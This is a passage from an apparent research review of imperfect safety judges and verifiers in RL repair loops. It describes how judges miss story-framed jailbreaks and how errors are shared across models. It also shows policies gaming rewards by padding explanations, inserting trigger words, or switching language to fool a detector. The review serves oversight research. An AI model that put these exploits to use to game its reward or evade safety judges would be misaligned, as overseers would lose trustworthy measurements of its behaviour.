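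A change in the outputs does not always make the oracle less reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, against a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key hidden from the judge. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the trained model's true accuracy, so the judge was slightly too strict throughout. This is good evidence that decay is not inevitable, but it comes from a short run on questions with known answers, and judgments of harmfulness rarely have an answer key.

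### Style, topic, length and new words

In 2025, Eiras and colleagues isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People then relabelled the rewritten versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the responses were. The table gives the results for the story style.

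| Judge | Missed failures: original → story | False alarms: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

The sample is small, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise amounts to 12 more missed responses out of 50. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, so a change of style can also help. The story result is a problem for a loop because asking for fiction is a common way to get around a refusal, and a search that discovers it will produce more of the failures that three of these four judges miss. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberately adding text to harmful responses could make some judges pass all of them.

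Judges' reliability also varies by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit violence. The study had no gold-standard labels and relied on consistency, including whether different judges gave the same verdict. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but this measure can't identify which, and two judges that agree may both be wrong.

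Longer outputs cause trouble for both judges and probes. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, scored 89.3% on research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens and 70.8% on coding records averaging about 49,400. Length is not the only difference between the tasks, since a coding record also includes failed attempts and later corrections that the judge must track. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. Developers who move a loop from single questions to long agent tasks should not reuse an accuracy figure measured on single questions.

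Judges may also err because they don't know a term. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term in the judge's prompt raised F1, a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, by an average of 0.06. Irrelevant explanations made no notable difference. An attacking model that invents code words would cause the same problem, and the loop would have no definitions to give the judge.

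### A Coin Flip for Safety

The largest human audit of these effects is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested 100 HarmBench requests on four open-weight models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. It used five methods: direct requests, GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's score, Best-of-N, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The design combines three shifts that affect judges in practice: attacks distort the responses, victim models write in different styles, and some topics are harder to judge than others.

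People rated 6,642 responses from 1 to 5 for harm, with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated compliance rather than competence, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The researchers then drew a set of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The four judges tested (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) often had an accuracy close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct requests varied with which model's responses it was judging, from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B. The average accuracy before the researchers removed difficult requests is reported as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most reliable raised it to 70%.

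A different threshold would not have made the judges reliable. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

False alarms from the judge change which attack looks strongest. An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of its responses, so more attempts create more chances for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would produce about ten false flags in 10,000 harmless attempts. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. A loop that trusted the uncorrected rates would concentrate its repairs on an attack that had done little real harm. Requiring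 several flagged responses to a request, instead of one, made the results more reliable.

The headline result covers only responses that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers asked people to label only those to save labour. The audit therefore reveals many false alarms but cannot show what share of all real failures StrongREJECT missed. The filter also removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. This probably explains much of the gap between the near-chance results and the 88.3% that Mu found for the same HarmBench classifier on a collection that included refusals. "Near chance" describes how well a judge sorts responses that another judge has already flagged as harmful. That is still a relevant test for a loop, because a loop collects flagged responses and tries to repair them.

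The paper lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are more likely to be right than the percentages, because the paper also notes that responses become rarer as the harm rating rises. If so, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. The accuracy figures for the balanced set do not depend on which are correct.

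Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For several of the requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

### When the judge shares the policy's blind spots

A judge that makes the same errors as the policy approves the outputs that need repair. If a policy gives a false answer because of its training data, a judge trained on similar data may accept it for the same reason.

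*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

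Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges of the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Loops often use a strong model to judge a weaker policy, as A3 does with Claude Sonnet 4 and the small Qwen model.

This evidence concerns factual questions, and some safety failures may be different. A jailbroken policy may still be able to identify its answer as harmful when asked to judge it, in which case a similar judge would catch the failure. Shared blind spots are a greater danger when the policy fails because it does not detect the problem, as with subtly bad medical advice or a false claim that it judges to be true.

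Nor does a high rate of wrongly accepted answers prove that judge and policy share a blind spot. As *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out, a lenient judge may accept wrong answers from every model. Gorbett and colleagues separate the two causes with a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

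$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rate rises fivefold to about 2.5%. In the worst case, the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the more accurate one does, and the rate is 5%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about this size in 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared errors fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from different families.

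Probes that read activations instead of text also reduced shared errors, from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, by being more accurate. Their errors were still at least as correlated as those of the models' written verdicts. Both models judged fixed claims in these tests. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

A model is a particularly poor sole judge of its own work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 generate candidate answers on seven benchmarks. Choosing among them by agreement with models from other families worked better than DeepSeek's own verification on all seven. The first method also used several models' opinions, so greater independence may not be the only reason it did better.

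Judges with very different designs can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. They gave three language-model judges the cases where Jev made its most confident errors on graded criteria. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent of Jev's. Using the judge vendors' more expensive models hardly changed the result. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore saved money but added little accuracy, and Jev's confident mistakes would never have reached the second judge.

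Some of those mistakes may be reasonable readings of an unclear standard. Among cases rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. But ambiguity cannot explain why the language models also repeated some of Jev's errors on cases where the raters were unanimous.

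## How oracle errors pass into the repaired model

When a loop repairs a model by reinforcement learning, the oracle's mistakes become part of the reward. The number of mistakes often matters less than whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs that cause them.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose an oracle passes good outputs with probability a and bad ones with probability b, and nothing else about an output affects the verdict. In the terms used so far, a is the specificity and b is one minus the sensitivity. If a share p of the policy's outputs are good, the average reward is

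$$a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

The constant b has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward. The useful part of the signal is therefore the true success rate multiplied by a − b.

Suppose an oracle gives good outputs an average reward of a = 0.9 and bad outputs an average reward of b = 0.3. If a repair raises the share of good outputs from 50% to 60%, the overall average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.66. With a perfect oracle it would rise by 0.10, so the oracle's errors shrink the measured improvement to 60% of its true size. If a equals b, the verdicts carry no information. If b exceeds a, improvements lower the reward. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the same repair lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.48, and training pushes the policy towards bad outputs.

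GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi note. The effect is largest when good or bad outputs are rare. When 95% of outputs are good, as they might be late in a repair, a perfect oracle separates the average advantages of good and bad outputs by about 4.6 in a large group. The oracle with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 separates them by about 1.8, or 39% as much. Most of the loss comes from false alarms, because almost all the outputs are good and the oracle might wrongly flag any of them.

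Gupta and Joshi summarise a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), in which a − b sets the speed of learning. A positive value slows learning without changing where it ends, zero stops it, and a negative value makes the policy collapse. The reassuring part of this result holds only without a penalty for drift. With the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of a good output against a bad one by

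$$e^{(a-b)/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 0.2 and 20% of the policy's outputs are good at the start. Training with a perfect oracle raises that share to about 97%, but training with the noisy one raises it to only 83%, however long training lasts. Random error here has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and corrupted the unit-test results that served as its reward. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they made a new random draw with a fixed probability of reversing all the results for that group of answers. Without noise, the trained model scored 0.890 on held-out problems. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about two points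 lower.

These averages come from three to six runs per setting and only 90 test problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the experiment doesn't establish a safe limit. Higher noise clearly did damage, lowering the best score during training by about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%.

Reversing whole groups is a fairly mild kind of corruption. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if this happens 10% of the time, the average update still points the right way at 80% of its strength. Reversing the results of individual answers can instead scramble the order within a group. The best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed, and 0.864 with 10% of individual results reversed. Most such comparisons rest on one or two runs.

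It is harder to establish whether missed failures or false alarms hurt more. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They marked correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct at separate rates, each from 0 to 50%, and concluded that false alarms do more damage. They argue that a false alarm removes useful signal, while a wrongly accepted answer can act as a mild disturbance that helps training.

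Their fitted equations weakly support this. The table shows the final accuracy the equations predict when only one type of error is present, at a rate of 30%.

| Model | Change from 30% false alarms | Change from 30% missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +7.8 points | +8.5 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters | −2.1 points | −6.1 points |

For the larger model, the two types of oracle error have nearly the same effect and both appear to help, which is a reason to distrust the fit near its edges. For the smaller model, missed failures are clearly worse. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once and advise caution about the apparent benefit of noise.

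Other evidence points the opposite way from their conclusion. Gupta and Joshi report that a − b was 0.3 in two noisy conditions of Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed failures, compared with 20.8 without noise. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but their method of adding noise cannot show which error is worse. They point out that swapping the rates does not change the distribution of advantages, apart from a small effect of formatting penalties. A developer has no good reason yet to prefer one type of *random* error for training, although a missed failure remains worse for the safety claim made afterwards.

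Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested whether more computation makes up for noise. Each doubling of the number of answers per prompt added about 3.4 points for the larger model. They conclude that this cannot close the gap, but their appendix shows it partly can. With 30% of verdicts flipped in both directions, the larger model trained on 64 answers per prompt did better than one trained on four answers with perfect verdicts. More answers average out random mistakes but don't correct a mistake that recurs on every answer of the same kind.

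### What five rounds of repair leave behind

An average error rate can hide a systematic error. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that check mathematical answers on answers that were off by one. One program accepted 16.0% of these. It accepted all of them when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

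Suppose a loop repairs a model against an oracle with a blind spot. At the start, 16% of the model's outputs are failures that the oracle always flags and 4% are failures that it always passes, so its sensitivity is 80%. The oracle raises no false alarms. Each round of repair halves the failures that the oracle flags and leaves the others unchanged.

| Rounds completed | Reported failure rate | True failure rate | Sensitivity |
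|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 8% | 12% | 67% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 33% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 11% |

After five rounds, the failure rate measured by the oracle is 0.5%, while the true rate is 4.5%. The oracle's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 11%, even though the oracle itself has not changed.

Another oracle also starts with 80% sensitivity but misses failures at random. The loop can then repair every kind of failure, so five halvings reduce the true failure rate from 20% to about 0.6%, and sensitivity stays at 80%. The reported rates are 16%, 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, as before, so someone who saw only the reports could not tell which oracle the loop had used.

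The rate of hidden failures, assumed to stay at 4%, could fall or rise. A repair may generalise, so that a model trained to refuse a blunt request also refuses the same request in a story, even though the judge would have passed an answer that complied. But if the hidden failures earn reward, reinforcement learning may make them more common.

### Errors that delay, stall or collapse training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect oracle to find out whether learning would be delayed, plateau or collapse. Their models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, learned to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. The true answer is always known in this task, so the researchers could track real accuracy throughout. With a perfect oracle, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

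Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning, as did systematic false alarms. When the check rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then improved as usual. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

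False alarms can't always be avoided in this way. If an oracle rejects every answer on some subject, the policy learns nothing from those answers because they all get the same verdict.

Checks that systematically missed failures did lasting damage. One check accepted answers that were merely close to the right number. By about step 50 it was passing nearly everything, and real accuracy plateaued. Two others accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise sensible working, and accuracy also plateaued. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct check.

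The difference lies in the behaviour that comes with the word. To get "python" into its answers, the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect oracle would give to the outputs containing the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^{*}$$

S_t is the set of outputs that contain trigger t, and A*ᵢ is the true advantage of output i. Suppose half of all answers are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A trigger's conditional advantage is then +0.6 if 80% of the answers containing it are correct, and −0.8 if only 10% are.

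They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually died out, because correct answers without them also earned reward. By analogy, a safety judge that passes any response opening with a warning might cause only a plateau, since a good answer can also open with a warning. A judge that passes anything containing detailed instructions would be much more dangerous.

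The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. The researchers halved the range of the check that accepted nearby numbers, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The narrower check made fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

Using a perfect check at one step in ten largely fixed the plateaus. Preventing collapse required the check at every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

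### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Plesner and colleagues' title suggests that verifier errors hardly matter, but Egashira and colleagues found an error that destroyed the model's ability. The two groups tested different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random noise at each encounter, so the policy had nothing to learn from it, while each of Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked every time. Chuyifei Zhang quotes Plesner and colleagues' warning that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

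In a less reassuring experiment from the same paper, the researchers replaced the unit tests with a language-model judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. This pattern fits oracle exploitation, although the researchers ran each judge only once and did not identify a particular exploit.

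The same error rate can also have different effects in different experiments. A 10% rate does less harm when the errors reverse whole groups than when they reverse single answers, and it may affect far more than 10% of rewards if the oracle combines several judgments. The length of training and the KL penalty determine whether a delay becomes a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi conclude that these differences explain most of the apparent contradictions in their 58 studies.

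Real oracles make both random and systematic errors, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate them. A more useful measurement would predict an oracle's effect on the repaired model before training.

### *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for such a measurement in an access-control setting for AI agents where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A gate is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks a tool call according to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model must explain a gate's decision by citing the features that caused it.

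The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that determines the decision whatever values the other features take, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. The program then scores the model's explanation on precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

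Suppose a decision has one minimal reason, consisting of three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three features scores 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, its recall is still perfect, but its precision drops to 3/8 and it scores about 0.55.

The researchers then damaged this reward in seven ways, each imitating a shortcut that developers take:

- **Outcome only:** rewards the correct decision and ignores the reasons.
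- **Sufficiency:** rewards citing enough features to fix the decision, with no deduction for extra ones.
- **Recall only:** rewards coverage of a minimal reason, also with no deduction for extras.
- **Extraction noise:** randomly misreads whether the explanation cites each feature.
- **Coarse taxonomy:** treats related features as the same.
- **Stale policy:** uses a gate with one rule missing.
- **Model judge:** uses Claude Haiku to identify the cited features.

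Before training, they tested every oracle except the model judge on explanations written to have a known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. Their main measure was selection error, the probability that the oracle prefers the worse of two outputs of different true quality, with a tie counting as half. A perfect oracle scores 0 and a coin flip 0.5. They also recorded whether each oracle was optimistic (scoring outputs above their true quality on average) or pessimistic (scoring them below it).

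For this kind of training, selection error is a better measure of an oracle than the average size of its mistakes. GRPO and similar methods compare answers within a group, so an oracle that scores every answer 0.3 too low changes no comparison. But an oracle whose scores are nearly right and in the wrong order trains the policy to prefer worse answers.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as the policy, which had a true quality of 0.731 on held-out gates before training. The researchers trained it for 150 steps against each oracle while also computing the true reward. Where the table gives two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

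| Oracle | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838; 0.905 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678; 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.030 | 0.844; 0.806 |
| Stale policy | 0.023–0.042, depending on the missing rule | 0.875; 0.840 |
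| Model judge | 0.090, from a later audit on the training gates | 0.865 |

The runs ended in four ways. Under the optimistic sufficiency and recall oracles, the policy exploited the reward by padding its explanations with more cited features. In the first sufficiency run, the oracle's final score was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would have missed the change.

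The outcome-only oracle gave the policy little signal. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the answers in a group all got the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Extraction noise weakened the signal, and the losses grew with the noise rate. A 15% rate here applies to each of ten features and so affects about 80% of explanations, which makes it more severe than the noise in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, even though the rate sounds as mild.

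Oracles that almost preserved the ranking did little harm. By the end, the stale policy scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 too low, but the trained policies were still about as good as those trained on the exact reward.

The model judge belongs in this harmless group. Its run ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected it to be exploited, because it scored the untrained policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. Their audit on the training gates found low selection error and slight pessimism, which is consistent with the harmless outcome, but they ran it only after these training runs, so it did not predict that outcome.

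In this experiment, the hand-written sufficiency check did serious damage because it applied the wrong formula to features it had read perfectly. The learned oracle did no measurable damage, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a correct formula turned its reading into a reward. The experiment therefore shows that a specification gap can be worse than a learned component's misreadings. It does not test a judge that must decide for itself whether an output is acceptable, and the learned oracle had only one run.

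### How well the audit predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised their results in a formula. They define damage as the true quality lost in comparison with training on the exact reward:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta_{\pm}\, s\, u$$

Here s is the selection error from the later audit on the training gates, u is the share of training steps in which rewards differed within the group, and β± is a fitted slope unrelated to the KL penalty. Because that audit came after the original runs, the formula describes them in hindsight. The slope was 1.81 for optimistic oracles and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking did about 2.3 times as much damage when the oracle was optimistic. An optimistic oracle tends to reward some bad behaviour that the policy can adopt, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

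Pessimism still does not protect against a large selection error. The oracle with 30% noise was pessimistic, but its policy ended at 0.641, about as low as the two policies that had learned to pad.

Repeating the experiments in different software gave mixed results. The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, and varied the precision of the weights, the size of the trainable adapter and the amount of initial training. The sufficiency oracle caused damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. Padding appeared each time. Optimistic oracles again had the steeper slope, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

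The size of the damage did not replicate. The original runs lost 0.218 on average to the sufficiency oracle, and the new ones lost 0.017 to 0.096. Adapter size, numerical precision and extra training did not explain the difference. The model's starting ability did matter in one comparison. A weaker version of Phi lost almost nothing, but after more initial training it lost 0.087, perhaps because a policy must be fairly competent before it can exploit an oracle.

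The audit can therefore suggest what kind of problem to expect, but its fitted slopes should not be used to forecast a loss. The policies in these experiments all performed the same narrow task, and none had more than about 4 billion parameters.

A final test on real access-control rules revealed a weakness in the exact reward. The model that had learned to pad again cited nearly every feature. Its precision was among the lowest of the models compared, but its F1 was the highest because citing everything happened to work well on those rules. So F1, which had exposed the padding on artificial gates, did not reveal it here.

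### When missed failures take over the accepted outputs

In the experiments, missed failures grow under some oracles and stay rare under others. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin derive a condition that separates the two cases. They assume a fixed oracle that raises no false alarms, and they treat training as smooth movement of the model's weights in the direction that most increases the reward.

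Let v be the share of outputs that the oracle passes, and h the share of those that are really missed failures. The share of outputs that are good is then v(1 − h), and its rate of change is

$$(1-h)\,\dot v - v\,\dot h$$

where a dot means change over time. The first term is the gain in good outputs as more outputs pass. The other is the loss as missed failures displace good outputs among those that pass. Their Proposition 3.1 says that training produces a period of rising reward and falling quality exactly when the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of missed failures among passed outputs rises from 20% to 40%, good outputs fall from 40% to 36% of the total.

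Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for h to grow. Let s_G be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make good outputs more likely (formally, the gradient of their log-probability). Let s_H be the same for missed failures and s_N for outputs that the oracle rejects. Training moves the weights along

$$g = v\left[(1-h)\,s_G + h\,s_H\right] = v(1-v)\left[(s_G - s_N) + h\,(s_H - s_G)\right]$$

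The two forms are equal because the three probabilities must add up to one. The logarithm of the odds of a missed failure against a good output changes at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g. Substituting the second form for g shows that h grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is the hack bias. Missed failures earn reward, so they contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. This term is never negative, and it increases with h if the directions stay the same.

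The first term is called leakage. It is positive when a change that favours good outputs over rejected ones also favours missed failures over good ones. For example, training a model to sound more responsible may turn some rejected answers into good ones, but answers that sound responsible and still contain dangerous instructions may increase even more. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, missed failures decline relative to good outputs.

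The smallest possible case is a model with one prompt and three possible answers (one good, one missed failure and one rejected), each with its own adjustable score. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2h, so the missed failure's share grows only if h is above one half, meaning the missed failure is already the more common of the two accepted answers. In a real model, the same weights affect many answers, so leakage can be positive and growth can start from a much smaller share.

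The condition describes one moment in training. The directions change with the weights, so growth can stop or reverse, though a rising h strengthens the hack bias, which tends to sustain the growth. A developer cannot evaluate the condition from the oracle's verdicts alone, because good outputs and missed failures receive the same verdict.

### When prompts share the same mistake

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined how updates on one prompt affect missed failures on another. They used a model with 101,706 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model gives two-digit answers to 64 single-digit multiplication problems. In the main experiment, the oracle accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They kept that error rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

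The best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, so wrong answers that the oracle accepts keep their original share of the probability on accepted answers. In actual training, however, that share changed from its initial 12.8%. It fell to 2.5% when the oracle accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and rose to an average of 16.0% when it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems.

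When the oracle accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on all problems. Training makes it less likely whenever the oracle rejects it, because the answer then receives less than the average reward on that problem. Training on the other problems therefore suppresses a mistake that the oracle accepts on only a few. To test this, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that no update could affect another problem. The number of problems sharing the mistake then made almost no difference.

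Under a rough version of the threshold, a particular wrong answer tends to gain probability if its accepted share exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. The accepted share is the fraction of the model's total probability for that answer that falls on prompts where the oracle accepts it, weighted by how strongly an update on one prompt affects the others. Because the pass rate rises during training, the same mistake can grow early and shrink later. The approximation leaves out other effects of similar size, and Li and colleagues present it as an indication of direction.

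The increase to 16.0% is also less certain than the fall to 2.5%. Across ten runs, the final share ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, though, the shared mistake grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the separate mistakes still declined. Ordinary GRPO gave a similar result. At still higher learning rates, the separate mistakes grew too.

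This gives some experimental support to the earlier suggestion that a trick spreads more easily when it works on many tasks. Listing trains by name is such a trick, but writing a wrong program usually isn't. Li and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation as a hypothesis and have not measured the overlap in earlier studies. Chuyifei Zhang's accepted errors also stayed level, although we would expect them to decline based on the small model.

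Fixing an oracle error common to all problems can improve the trained model more than fixing errors specific to each problem. Li and colleagues started with an oracle that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one common to all problems and one specific to each. They then removed either the common answer or all the specific ones, which eliminates the same number of errors. At the ordinary learning rate, removing the common answer left the trained model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the specific ones did. At the higher rate, the difference was 38 points. The oracle's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the training scores would not have revealed the difference.

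If larger models behave the same way, a safety judge that passes any harmful answer written as a story needs correcting before one that misses as many unrelated failures. A stronger KL penalty is not a reliable substitute for correcting the judge. When the oracle's mistakes were unrelated, the stronger penalty returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it also prevented the model from unlearning wrong answers.

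## How a policy exploits a learned oracle

A learned oracle's errors tend to recur across prompts. If it overrates a phrase or style on one question, it usually does so on others, so training can teach the policy to use that phrase or style widely, which is called oracle exploitation.

### Noise, overfitting and deception

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

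$$J = r + B + \epsilon$$

Here r is the true quality of an output, B is the systematic error from the judge's biases, and ε is noise, which the policy cannot learn to produce. The policy exploits the judge when average B rises while average r stays level or falls.

Exploiting an oracle is different from overfitting to test questions. An overfitted policy does worse on new questions than on the ones it trained on, even when the same oracle judges both, whereas an exploit usually works on new questions too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. On held-out problems, the judge's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. A loop that tested this model on new problems with the same judge would have recorded an improvement.

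Deception requires a model that represents the truth in some way and aims to mislead the judge. Exploitation needs only a process that makes high-scoring outputs more common. This follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. As the penalty β weakens, the average quality of the answers to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Cov}(r,B)$$

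and the average bias changes at the rate Var(B) + Cov(r, B). The variances and the covariance describe the policy's current answers, and the noise averages out.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for quality and 0.2 for the judge's bias, and the two have a correlation of −0.6, so the answers that the judge overrates tend to be worse. Quality then rises at a rate of 0.09 − 0.036 = 0.054. Once training has removed most of the bad answers, the standard deviation of quality might be only 0.1. If the other values stay the same, the rate becomes 0.01 − 0.012 = −0.002, and quality starts to fall whether or not the model intends to exploit the judge.

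Simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* show the same pattern. When missed failures initially made up 10% of accepted outputs, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Which biases a policy finds

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to measure how soon a policy would exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and healthcare prompts, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid output format. They used the unmodified score to measure quality.

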